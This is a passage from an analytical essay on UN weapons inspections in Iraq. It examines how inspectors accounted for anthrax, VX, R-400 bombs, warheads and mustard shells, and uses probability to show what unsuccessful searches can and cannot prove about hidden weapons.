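remainder = made + imported − used − lost − verifiably destroyed

Every term is an estimate, and an error in any of them changes the remainder by the same amount. The remainder rises by 100 shells if inspectors overstate production by 100, or if an army's records leave out 100 shells that it fired. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but nobody can tell from the remainder whether they have.

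The remainder is often a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in one of them can be bigger than the remainder. A 2% error in a count of 100,000 shells is 2,000 shells. The final term includes only destruction that inspectors can verify, so a weapon that a state destroyed without proof stays in the remainder indefinitely.

Suppose a state made 8,000 chemical shells and imported 2,000 more. It fired 7,500 in a war, lost 300 in fires and retreats, and later blew up the remaining 2,200 without inspectors present. It has none left, and its declaration is fully accurate. But one division's firing records burned, nobody wrote reports on most of the losses, and the explosions left only 1,700 of the 2,200 shells in pieces large enough to identify.

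| Term | What happened | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Imported | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Used | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| Lost | 300 | 100 |
| Destroyed | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| Remainder | 0 | 1,100 |

The inspectors would have to report 1,100 chemical shells unaccounted for, 11% of everything the state ever had. If the state had also made 500 shells without recording them and still had them in a bunker, those shells would not appear in the table. The inspectors would therefore report the same 1,100 for an honest state and for one with a secret stockpile.

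UNSCOM warned in 1999 that many of its balances started from totals Iraq had declared, and that accounting for a declared total did not mean anyone had verified that total.

The method worked best for Iraq's imported Scud missiles. Iraq declared that it had bought 819 and had used 8 before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched the destruction of another 48, and Iraq said it had destroyed the last 85 on its own. These figures add up to 819. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery data and engine serial numbers, independent sources confirmed many of the launches, and inspectors dug up the remains of 83 of the 85 engines. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members accepted that Iraq had accounted for 817 of the 819.

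In 2003 UNMOVIC reopened the account of Iraq's Scuds. It questioned Iraq's claim to have used 14 of them as targets in a project to develop missile interception, because it doubted that Iraq would have used up valuable missiles that way. Iraq had documents to support the claim, but there was little independent evidence, so UNMOVIC could not rule out that Iraq had kept some missiles. The ISG later found no evidence that it had.

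One Iraqi air force document added up to 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent to the amount unaccounted for, because it cast doubt on how many aerial bombs Iraq had used. Iraq declared that it had used almost 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI. Iraqi officials took the document back from the chief inspector in July 1998. UNMOVIC finally received the document, which showed 6,526 fewer bombs used, about a third of the declared total. Those bombs would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard. Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 without the records of three airbases, which had been lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. In March 2003, UNMOVIC was still reviewing that explanation, and nobody had found any of the bombs.

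### False declarations, unexplained quantities and existing weapons

Inspectors who compare a declaration with the evidence may conclude that the declaration is false, that a quantity is unexplained, or that a weapon exists. Each of these findings needs different evidence, but people often treated them as equivalent in Iraq's case.

Inspectors can show that a declaration is false with one solid contradiction, such as an aerial photograph of an empty desert on the day when crews were supposedly blowing up warheads there. To show that a quantity is unexplained, they only have to subtract the amount accounted for from the total. But to show that a weapon exists, they must either find it or have good evidence that it once existed and good reason to reject every other explanation of what became of it.

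The truthful state in the example had 1,100 unexplained shells but no actual ones. A state can also lie about when or where it destroyed a weapon, as Iraq did with its missile launchers, so its declaration can be false even though the weapon is gone. If a state has a prohibited weapon that it did not declare, its declaration is false, but a false declaration does not prove that the state has such a weapon.

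Under Resolution 1441, a false statement could count against Iraq even if it concealed no weapon, so the inspectors had good reason to report all three findings. But the danger to other countries depended on whether the weapons existed.

### Anthrax

Anthrax was the hardest case for a material balance because almost every quantity was uncertain. In 1999 UNSCOM declined to draw up a balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figures for either side. The ISG could not draw one up after the war either.

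Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax: 20 litres at Al Salman, a research site, in 1989 and 8,425 litres at Al Hakam in 1990. The 1990 figure matched an annual report from Al Hakam that UNSCOM considered credible.

To test Iraq's declared total, UNSCOM estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Iraq's equipment could have produced about 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the growth medium it could not account for was enough for about 15,000 to 25,000. Production needs both, so the lower range is more useful. Subtracting the declared amount leaves roughly 6,000 to 16,000 litres of possible undeclared anthrax, which is also the range UNSCOM gave for the additional amount. But Iraq may have made less than it could have, and the unused growth medium may have spoiled.

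UNMOVIC also tried to work out what Iraq had actually done, starting with how much anthrax it needed. Iraq had made only 170 litres by August 1990, then gave the agent high priority as war approached. Engineers were converting aircraft fuel tanks into sprayers, which UNMOVIC believed were meant for anthrax. They planned 12, each holding more than 2,000 litres, so filling them all would have taken over 24,000 litres. By Iraq's account, only about 3,400 litres remained after staff had filled the bombs and warheads. UNMOVIC therefore found it implausible that production had stopped at the end of 1990.

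This is reasonable evidence of a motive, though it is weaker than the figure of 24,000 makes it seem. Iraq said it had finished only three tanks and a prototype, which would have held about 8,800 litres in total, though UNMOVIC suspected there were more. Amer al-Sa'adi had also told inspectors that the tanks might have carried botulinum toxin.

UNMOVIC next tried to work out where and when Iraq could have made undeclared anthrax. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on two fermenters and a mobile tank at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin. The Al Hakam report for 1990 recorded no anthrax production at the vaccine plant, so UNMOVIC concluded that staff had probably made it there between 1 and 15 January 1991, just before the bombing began. A senior scientist at the plant confirmed that the fermenters had been running in those two weeks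 but could not say what was in them.

The inspectors estimated that the fermenters at Al Daura and Al Hakam could have produced about 7,000 litres of anthrax between them if both sites had made it for the whole fortnight. UNMOVIC also had what it called credible information, from a source it did not identify, that Iraq's total stock of biological agent at the time of the war was 7,000 litres larger than declared. It judged that the extra agent was most likely all anthrax.

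The match between these two figures is the best evidence in the argument if the figures were independent, but the published document does not give enough detail to tell whether they were. Elsewhere, UNMOVIC described its production figures as maximums, calculated by assuming that Iraq had used its fermenters to full capacity.

The growth medium could not settle the matter. Making 7,000 litres of anthrax would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen. This is consistent with UNMOVIC's theory and with almost any other, because 140 kilograms is only about a third of 1% of the roughly 43 tonnes of growth media that Iraq had imported. Inspectors had also supervised the destruction of some 1,400 kilograms of unidentified media. UNMOVIC acknowledged that 140 kilograms was within its margin of error for yeast extract and that further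 questions to Iraq were unlikely to make the figure more precise. In the anthrax cluster, it still asked Iraq to explain the missing growth media.

The same test was more conclusive for botulinum toxin. The fermenters could have produced another 7,000 litres, but UNMOVIC did not accept the higher figure because Iraq did not have enough unexplained growth medium to make significant undeclared amounts. The test did not work for anthrax because the amount of yeast extract required was too small.

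Iraq said it had kept all its bulk biological agent, including anthrax, at Al Hakam during the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed it there that July and August. UNMOVIC doubted this because Iraq had ordered dangerous materials out of its weapons plants by 15 January, and because a bomb on Al Hakam could have spread anthrax as far as Baghdad. UNMOVIC also had undisclosed information, from which it estimated that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of agent at other sites, including about 10,000 litres of anthrax.

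If so, Iraq would have had to bring the agent back to Al Hakam to destroy it there. UN chemical inspectors had already arrived in Iraq in June, and staff at Al Hakam were busy removing signs of the weapons programme. UNMOVIC thought it improbable that anyone would have taken thousands of litres of anthrax back to a site that inspectors might visit at any time. It concluded that the destruction at Al Hakam had very probably not happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

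The last step does not follow, because even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam in July 1991, it could have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC itself raised this possibility a few lines later, when it asked for proof of any destruction after the date Iraq had declared. UNSCOM had also found live anthrax in the ground at the Al Hakam disposal site, so somebody had dumped at least some of it there.

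The ISG's interviews supported much of the earlier reasoning. According to *Biological Warfare*, Iraqi staff admitted that they had concealed how they moved and destroyed bulk agent in the first half of 1991, including some anthrax that they dumped near a palace. The ISG also judged that Iraq had never accurately disclosed how much anthrax it had produced. But it concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed what was left, though it could not fully document this. For example, a former official told the ISG that nobody knew what had become of a 2,200-litre tank of anthrax that had stayed underground at Al Hakam during the war.

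UNMOVIC was justified in finding that Iraq's account of its anthrax was false and that a large quantity was unaccounted for, but it did not have enough evidence for a strong presumption that the anthrax had survived.

### The R-400 bombs

Bombs are easier to count than litres of biological agent, and in early 2003 Iraq dug up many of the R-400 aerial bombs it said it had destroyed. Iraq developed the R-400 in 1990 for low-level attacks, and each bomb held about 90 litres of agent. Most were for chemical weapons, but Iraq said it had made 200 casings for biological agents and filled 157 of them: 100 with botulinum toxin, 50 with anthrax and 7 with aflatoxin. It declared that it had destroyed all 157 at the Al Aziziyah bombing range in 1991.

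The total number of R-400s was in doubt. Iraq declared 1,200 in 1992 and raised the figure to 1,550 after it admitted having a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM could not count the 500 or so that the explosions had shattered, so it asked Iraq about the parachute tail sections, which had to come from an imported type of bomb. Each R-400 needed one, so the number of tails would set an upper limit on the number of R-400s. Iraq supplied the information, but UNSCOM left before its inspectors could check it in the field.

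UNSCOM had dug at Al Aziziyah in 1997 and found the remains of about two dozen bombs before stopping because of the danger from unexploded munitions. In February 2003 Iraq started digging there again, with UNMOVIC monitoring the site. By 3 March the crews had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. According to *Biological Warfare*, UNMOVIC eventually accounted for 104 bombs from this dig and 24 from the 1997 one, 128 in all. That left 29 of the 157 bombs Iraq had declared.

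Before the digging ended, UNMOVIC doubted that it would settle the issue. The base plates of biological and chemical R-400s looked the same, and might have been identical to those of the conventional bomb on which Iraq had based the design. Some fragments had the black stripe or epoxy lining that Iraq had used for biological bombs, but tests could not confirm what the recovered bombs had contained.

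Mahmud Bilal told the ISG after the war that the figure of 157 was too high. He said that crews had destroyed only 133 or 134 filled bombs at the range, and that the 2003 excavations had recovered the remains of all of them. If he was right, almost all of the 29 missing bombs had never been there.

Bilal also had to explain what had happened to the rest of the 200 biological casings. The table compares his version with Iraq's declaration.

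| Biological R-400 casings | Iraq's declaration | Bilal's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Filled and destroyed at Al Aziziyah | 157 | 133 or 134 |
| Destroyed empty at Al Muthanna | 37 | 60 or 61 |
| Defective and thrown into a river | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 199 to 201 |

Both versions add up to about 200, so the total cannot show which is correct. The physical evidence favours Bilal's. The excavations produced far fewer than 157 bombs, and UNSCOM's data showed that it had supervised the destruction of 58 R-400s at Al Muthanna, close to his figure. But only 30 of the bombs on a videotape of that destruction had the black stripe, and Bilal's belief that the others were also biological casings cannot be checked from their markings. He also already knew how many bombs the excavation crews had found when he gave his account.

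The ISG was more cautious than Bilal. It called the evidence for the original number uncertain, judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 bombs, and said that fragments of up to 25 more might still be in the ground.

Iraq's declaration on the R-400s was false in at least one respect, because it said that Iraq had never sent biological R-400s to Al Walid airbase and had destroyed them all by August 1991, but a photograph showed some there that October. The figure of 157 was probably too high, but a state that overstates its weapons is more likely to be mistaken than lying. In March 2003 the inspectors could fairly say that about 29 biological bombs were unaccounted for, but they had no good evidence that any filled bombs still existed. UNMOVIC wrote only that it could not discount the possibility, which would be true if almost any number of bombs were missing.

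### The special missile warheads

Inspectors accounted for nearly all of the 75 special warheads that Iraq declared. They supervised the destruction of 30, all of them chemical, and after UNSCOM's excavations at most two of the other 45 remained unaccounted for.

However, counting the warheads did not establish what they had contained. Of the 25 biological warheads, Iraq said that 16 had held botulinum toxin, five anthrax and four aflatoxin. UNSCOM's laboratories then found traces of anthrax in the remains of seven warheads, and Iraq changed its account. Without records of the filling, nobody could establish the correct numbers. Any error also affects the accounting for anthrax, because the amount in the warheads must be subtracted from the total Iraq produced.

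The chemical warheads raised a more serious problem. Iraq said that the 20 it had destroyed in secret had held only alcohols, which crews would have mixed with a second ingredient shortly before launch to make a nerve agent similar to sarin. In 1998 an American laboratory found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on some of the remains, along with a chemical used to stabilise VX. Iraq denied ever putting VX into warheads. In a second round of tests, one laboratory found a compound that could have come from a nerve agent or another source, possibly a detergent, while two others found no nerve agent products. International experts consulted by UNSCOM that October still concluded that the evidence conflicted with Iraq's declaration.

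UNMOVIC was not sure about the total of 75 either. Some Iraqi officials had once spoken of 75 chemical warheads and 25 biological ones, 100 in all, but Al-Sa'adi later said this had been a mistake. UNSCOM had tried to check the number by counting the metal rings used in each warhead's structure, and between 16 and 30 were unaccounted for. Iraq said it had built warheads only from rings imported ready to use. It had also imported rings that needed more machining and could be used in either a warhead or the body of a missile. Several thousand of these were in Iraq in 1998, and Iraqi engineers used about half of them in the Al Samud II missile while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC concluded that it could no longer count those rings accurately.

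There was strong evidence against Iraq's account. Iraq had given false locations for where it hid the warheads, and physical evidence contradicted its claim that crews had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time. The contents of some warheads were also unexplained. But the evidence that any warheads still existed was weak, because Iraq had produced remains for nearly every one it declared. Iraq would have to have built more warheads than it declared, which could not be established from a few missing rings.

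### VX

Iraq admitted to making 3.9 tonnes of VX, 2.4 tonnes between late 1987 and May 1988 and 1.5 tonnes in 1990. It said both batches had degraded and that it had discarded them. In 1998, experts assembled by UNSCOM judged that Iraq could have made as much as 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, though of uncertain quality. Like the higher anthrax figures, this was an estimate of capacity.

The documents for 1988 broadly supported Iraq's figures, but Iraq had almost no documents for 1990. It offered inventories from December 1990 and January 1991 to show that it had no VX left by then. UNMOVIC pointed out that the inventories listed neither the 1.5 tonnes of VX that Iraq said it had kept until the summer of 1991 nor the chemical used to make it. The inventories therefore could not show that Iraq had no other VX.

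In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure how much VX it had dumped in the soil. UNMOVIC replied that it was more concerned with whether Iraq had learned to make VX that would last in storage. VX made by the method Iraq had used in 1988 stayed usable for one to eight weeks. A slower method gave a purer product that might have lasted for years with a stabiliser, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made any significant quantity that way before the Gulf War. Large amounts of the raw materials for VX were also unaccounted for.

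After the war the Special Advisor to the DCI reported that Iraq had disposed of 1.5 tons of spoiled VX at Al Muthanna, which agrees with Iraq's figure. But the ISG found that Iraq had lied about using VX in weapons. Iraq had dropped three VX bombs on Iran, though it had declared that it filled them in 1988 to test how well VX kept in storage.

Iraq's VX declaration was false on an important point, and the inspectors were right to suspect this and to treat the raw materials as unexplained. But the lie concerned three bombs that Iraq had used 15 years earlier and was not evidence of a stockpile in 2003.

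### The mustard shells

The missing mustard shells were a small part of the arsenal but more worrying. Iraq had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mostly mustard, and declared that 13,500 were left before the Gulf War. It could not account for about 550 of these, which held only a couple of tonnes of agent, and said it had lost them shortly after the war.

Iraq argued that the shells no longer mattered because the mustard would have broken down long ago. In 1998 UNSCOM tested a dozen mustard shells recovered from an old storage site and found the agent still 94% to 97% pure. UNMOVIC got a similar result in 2003. About 450 mustard bombs, which Iraq said a fire had destroyed, were also unaccounted for. They would have held far more agent than the shells, about 70 tonnes, but Iraqi documents recorded many mustard bombs leaking as the agent inside them degraded.

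In March 2003 Iraq told UNMOVIC that the gap of 550 shells might be only a bookkeeping error, because its accounts had used approximate numbers. This was plausible, since 550 is less than 1% of the shells Iraq had filled, but it was hard to reconcile with Iraq's earlier claim that it had lost the shells.

Senior officials gave the ISG still more accounts. Most said that the shells had burned by accident on a trailer near Karbala. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, a former head of the military industry, said that the Special Republican Guard still had all 550 at Suwayrah, south-east of Baghdad, in early 2003. He also said that a senior committee discussed the shells and that Iraq declared them just before the war. Another official remembered a discussion of mustard shells but said that it was about the fire. The explanation about approximate numbers, which Iraq submitted that same month, also fits poorly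 with Huwaysh's account. The Special Advisor to the DCI could not resolve the conflict and was still concerned about the shells in September 2004.

Of all these cases, the missing mustard shells gave the inspectors the best reason to worry that usable weapons might remain. Iraq had certainly filled such shells, the agent would still have worked, and Iraq had not given a consistent account of what happened to the missing ones. The inspectors had enough evidence to call the shells unexplained and keep looking, but an accounting error or a fire could also explain the gap, so they could not conclude that the shells still existed.

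### What would still have worked in 2003

A material balance includes a weapon whether or not it still works. By 2003 any agent left from before the Gulf War was at least 12 years old, and some of it would have been useless. The table gives UNMOVIC's assessments.

| Agent | Likely condition by 2003 |
|---|---|
| Mustard in artillery shells | Still highly pure |
| Sarin and cyclosarin | Unlikely to be usable; Iraq's product fell below 40% purity within 3 to 12 months |
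| VX made by Iraq's 1988 method | Unusable after a few weeks |
| VX made by the slower method | Could be usable if stabilised, but Iraq had probably made little |
| Botulinum toxin | Little or no potency left |
| Anthrax spores | Could survive in liquid if properly stored, and indefinitely if dried |

Decay made some of the large unaccounted-for quantities much less important. Iraq had declared about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, and UNSCOM thought it could have made at least twice as much. Any toxin that remained would have been nearly harmless. UNMOVIC still wanted to know how much Iraq had produced, because fermenters making botulinum toxin could not have been making anthrax at the same time.

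Anthrax and mustard could survive if stored well, so a few tonnes or a few thousand litres unaccounted for could still matter. But the *Biological Warfare* volume judged that any R-400 bombs that had escaped destruction, including those that had held anthrax, would probably contain only degraded agent.

In January 2003 UNMOVIC found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse south-west of Baghdad, and a few more turned up at another depot. Iraq said it had overlooked the 12 since 1991. Liquid in one warhead proved to be contaminated water, consistent with Iraq's use of coloured water to imitate chemical agents in trials. UNMOVIC said the find could be a sign that Iraq had no complete inventory of these munitions.

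According to the Special Advisor to the DCI, the ISG recovered dozens more old chemical munitions from May 2004 onwards, including a sarin artillery shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb. All of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war. The ISG could not tell whether Iraq had declared them or tried to destroy them.

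## When the absence of weapons can be shown

Old chemical munitions were still turning up in 2004, so Iraq's claim to have none was false, even though the ISG judged that the stockpile was gone. A claim that covers every shell in a large country is very hard to establish. People often explain this by saying that one cannot prove a negative, meaning that no evidence is enough to establish that something does not exist or did not happen. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of its history of the inspections, calls trying to prove a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Yet the same chapter concludes that monitoring gave assurance that Iraq had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1991, which is also a negative.

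### Bounded and unbounded claims

The saying that you can't prove a negative is wrong as a general rule. Anyone can show that a drawer contains no scissors by opening it, and a suspect can disprove a robbery charge by showing that they were in another city at the time.

The claim about the drawer is bounded because it concerns something easy to recognise in a space small enough to search completely. "There is no uranium enrichment plant at these sites" is also bounded, because inspectors can visit every site on the list and the plant would need a lot of specialised equipment. "There is no anthrax anywhere in Iraq" is unbounded, because a few litres would fit in a rucksack and no team could search every place where someone might put one.

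In 2002, Iraq claimed that it had destroyed its old weapons, kept none back, and made no new ones after the inspectors left in 1998. The first claim concerns an event, not an absence, and Iraq struggled to prove it because it had destroyed or falsified so much of the evidence.

Iraq's claim that it had kept no weapons could not be confirmed by searching any limited set of places. The remains of destroyed weapons could not prove it either, as long as it was uncertain how many weapons Iraq had originally held.

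Iraq's claim to have made no new weapons is also a negative, but it covers only about four years, and production requires staff, buildings and supplies that inspectors can investigate. UNMOVIC wrote in March 2003 that it had to "verify the absence" of any new activity, with no declared stocks or weapons factories from that period to start from. It asked Iraq for private interviews, full details of foreign suppliers, and the employment records since 1998 of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes. If the former weapons scientists could all show that they had been doing other work, a secret programme would have needed new scientists.

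Iraq's account of its weapons programmes was incomplete. It listed fewer than 132 experts for the entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's databases listed more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at the main plant alone. Iraq had also not properly identified the suppliers of almost 500 missile-related imports. UNMOVIC warned that even full answers might not bring certainty, but it expected them to raise its confidence.

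### What an unsuccessful search is worth

A simple formula shows how much a search that finds nothing should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the weapons exist. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find them if they were there. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that they exist is:

P(present | not found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

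The numerator is the chance that the weapons exist and the search misses them. The denominator adds the chance that there are no weapons, so it is the total chance that the search finds nothing. The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake something harmless for a weapon.

If 900 of 1,000 countries with equally suspicious histories had hidden weapons, p would be 0.9. A search with a detection probability of 0.8 would find the weapons in 720 of the 900 and miss them in 180. It would also find nothing in the 100 countries without weapons. Of the 280 countries where the search found nothing, 180, or 64%, would have weapons. The table gives results for other invented numbers.

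| Detection probability (d) | Result if p = 0.9 | Result if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A search that finds no weapons is evidence that there are none, as long as d, its chance of finding any that exist, is above zero. If the search was poor, the evidence is very weak. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when nobody looked or the search could not have found anything. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* describes visits to Iranian sites by IAEA inspectors who did not use satellite positioning equipment, so they could not be sure that their hosts had taken them to the right places. Iran then presented their statements of "no findings" as a clean bill of health.

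How thorough a search must be also depends on the starting probability that Iraq had weapons. To bring that probability down to 0.05, someone who starts at 0.5 needs a search with about a 0.95 chance of finding weapons if they exist, while someone who starts at 0.9 needs a chance of about 0.994. Iraq's record of false declarations was a good reason to start high. Two governments with different starting probabilities could accept the same inspection results and still reasonably disagree about whether Iraq had weapons.

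Repeated searches help if they have different weaknesses. Ten independent searches, each with a detection probability of 0.2, have a combined detection probability of about 0.89. But if the weapons are on a truck and all ten teams search buildings, the extra searches add nothing.

An empty site can be evidence of successful concealment, even though it also makes it less likely that Iraq has any weapons. Suppose the starting probability of 0.9 is made up of 0.6 for badly hidden weapons, which a search finds nine times in ten, and 0.3 for well-hidden ones, which it finds one time in ten. After a search finds nothing, the probability of well-hidden weapons rises from 0.3 to 0.63, but the probability that there are any weapons falls from 0.9 to 0.77.

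Keeping the probability that Iraq had weapons at 0.9 after every empty site means treating d, the chance that inspectors would find weapons if they existed, as zero. In that case there was no point in sending inspectors. Raising the probability after an empty site is a mistake, because finding weapons would then have to make them less likely.

After the invasion, Hans Blix heard several explanations of why the searchers had found no weapons: Iraq had moved them to Syria, buried them too deep to dig up in time, given them to terrorists, or destroyed them just before the inspectors or the Americans arrived. The sites would have been empty in any of these cases, but also if Iraq had no weapons. Blix told Pomper and Kerr, in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that he would like to see evidence for any of the explanations.

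### What the inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC conducted 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, and the IAEA conducted 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC had not been to 88 of its sites before, and the IAEA had not been to 27 of its sites. UNMOVIC (2003) told the Council that it had carried out its first 550 or so inspections without notice and that Iraq had almost always let its teams in promptly. The inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming.

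Most of the important finds concerned missiles. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samud II missiles, a type that Iraq had tested to 183 kilometres, 33 more than the limit. It also found 231 illegal missile engines and an undeclared drone with a wingspan of more than seven metres. The chemical and biological finds were small: some empty rocket warheads, part of a cluster munition, modified spray tanks, and no more than a litre of an ingredient for mustard agent. Apart from the Al Samud II, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reported no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes and no significant quantities of prohibited items.

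Inspectors who could find a litre of one chemical had a fair chance of noticing a working chemical weapons plant, so their results were useful evidence that Iraq had not restarted large-scale production. The results were weaker evidence that no one had carefully hidden a few tanks or shells.

Foreign intelligence about where to look should have improved the inspectors' chances of finding weapons. Blix told Pomper and Kerr that the inspectors had visited many sites on such tips and found something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. These poor results were also a reason to lower the starting probability that Iraq had such weapons, because the same kinds of sources, satellite images and defectors, had helped persuade governments that it did.

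The inspections did little to support Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its old weapons. As Blix told the Council, neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of items unaccounted for. An empty warehouse in 2003 cannot show what happened to its contents in 1991. Witnesses might have helped, but UNMOVIC obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested and left before it could question more than a handful of the people who had reportedly taken part in the destruction.

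Nobody could work out the probability that inspectors would detect hidden weapons from UNSCOM's earlier record either. Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that UNSCOM destroyed, and for many years neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC made a significant find. Blix pointed out that Iraq might have destroyed the remaining weapons or hidden them effectively.

### Why the nuclear question was easier

The IAEA came much closer to a conclusion. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, also dealt with three allegations about Iraqi purchases.

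The first concerned high-strength aluminium tubes, which some governments feared were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The IAEA examined design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and traced their unusual specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from a few rockets imported before 1987. It concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

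Inspectors also checked 12 types of magnet that Iraq had declared and found that none could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. But Iraq probably had the expertise to make suitable magnets, so the IAEA planned to keep watching. Finally, the IAEA compared documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger with genuine letters from Niger's government. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) concluded that the documents were forgeries but added that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

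The IAEA had several advantages over the biological inspectors. In December 1998 it had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues, only some questions about the past. One of those questions, according to an IAEA report on ReliefWeb, was the lack of evidence that Iraq had definitively abandoned its programme. Answering it required Iraq to prove a negative, and the IAEA dealt with this by designing its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq might try again.

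A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The IAEA had removed Iraq's weapon-usable material by 1994 and kept the remaining known uranium under seal. When inspectors counted, weighed and tested the uranium store at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, in December 2002, they found no discrepancies. They also accounted for every critical machine tool they had tagged before 1998. Fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked at its successor company.

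Nuclear work can also leave traces. The IAEA took 91 samples from in and around Iraq's main rivers and waterways, and drove a vehicle with radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres. The water survey found radioactive material from permitted medical use. This was a useful test of the survey's sensitivity, though a small centrifuge workshop might have been harder to detect.

ElBaradei had told the Council in February that inspectors could assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. That confidence would not have been justified for biological weapons, because the bacteria needed to start a programme fit in a small box of vials and vaccine plants use the same fermenters as weapons plants. Iraqi scientists had also developed a growth medium from milk and corn by-products,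 which *Biological Warfare* describes as impossible to monitor. From 1991 to 1995, Iraq had presented its main anthrax plant, Al Hakam, to inspectors as a civilian factory.

After the war the ISG found that the Iraqi intelligence service had run several laboratories in the Baghdad area unknown to both UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. Some had equipment suitable for research on biological weapons. The ISG had no evidence that the laboratories had done such work for the military, but it could not establish everything they had done. This is a rare case in which inspectors are known to have missed something that was there.

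Even the IAEA's nuclear inspectors had not completed their review when they left Iraq. ElBaradei said that "inherent uncertainties" in any verification would require long-term monitoring.

### The search for mobile laboratories

Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. According to the reports, which were fairly consistent, a small factory usually consisted of three large trucks, one carrying the fermenters, another the mixing tanks and a third the equipment for processing and storing the product. Iraq admitted considering the idea in the late 1980s but said it had rejected it as impractical. UNMOVIC could not question the people behind the reports.

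Trucks carrying mobile weapons facilities would have been very hard to find among the many thousands on Iraq's roads. Their operators could also have parked or dismantled them before the inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC looked for sites where the trucks could have connected to water or power, and proposed a system of movable checkpoints with helicopters and drones overhead, but it left Iraq before it could set the system up. Although its searches had found no mobile facilities, this was only weak evidence that there were none, because the searches were so unlikely to detect them.

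The ISG, which had far better access, interviewed more than 60 people and searched numerous sites but found no suitable equipment or documents. It also examined two trailers, recovered near Irbil and Mosul in 2003, that had initially looked like mobile laboratories. It judged that they were almost certainly built only to produce hydrogen and that making biological agents in them would have been impractical. Yet *Biological Warfare* states that the ISG "cannot disprove the existence" of transportable fermentation systems in Iraq.

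This is literally true, and would probably have remained true after another hundred interviews, because looting and staff turnover had damaged some of the sites and a truck can be taken apart. But the ISG had also concluded that its key source on the trucks was unreliable, and this may have mattered more than the searches. Suppose the source's story had justified a starting probability of 0.9 that the trucks existed, and that without it the figure would have been 0.1. An unsuccessful search with only a 0.5 chance of finding the trucks if they existed would reduce the 0.1 to about 0.05, but the 0.9 only to about 0.82.

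### Ritter's case for judging capability

If inspectors cannot rule out every hidden item, they could instead ask whether a state still has a meaningful capability to produce or use banned weapons. Scott Ritter, who had led the UNSCOM unit that investigated Iraqi concealment, proposed this test for Iraq in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter 2000). He called it qualitative disarmament, in contrast to quantitative disarmament, which requires an account of every weapon and component. He argued that UNSCOM could have found Iraq qualitatively disarmed as early as 1997.

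Ritter proposed judging Iraq's disarmament by large activities, which are easier to detect than small objects. He accepted that Iraq might still have several hundred mustard shells but thought they had little military value, since an effective artillery attack would take thousands. A 1998 UNSCOM paper had warned that Iraq could spread its chemical weapons equipment among ordinary factories, where every piece would have a legitimate use. Ritter replied that the pieces make a weapons plant only when assembled in a particular configuration, which inspectors would recognise. A worthwhile production run would also need several hundred tons of ingredients. He wanted the Council to adopt the qualitative test, lift sanctions once Iraq met it, and keep inspectors in Iraq indefinitely to watch for rearmament.

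Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, both former heads of UNSCOM, feared that Iraq could quickly start making chemical and biological agents again. Ritter's answer is convincing for chemical weapons but weaker for biological ones. He wrote that these need "a large and sophisticated infrastructure", and that Iraq could not build a viable programme without new money and technology. The ISG later judged that Iraq could have restarted an elementary programme within a few weeks to a few months. It identified a drug factory at Samarra that could have been converted to make agent in four or five weeks. If inspectors visited such a plant only every few months, it could produce a batch and return to normal between visits. Inspectors also could not visit the intelligence service's laboratories unless they knew the laboratories existed.

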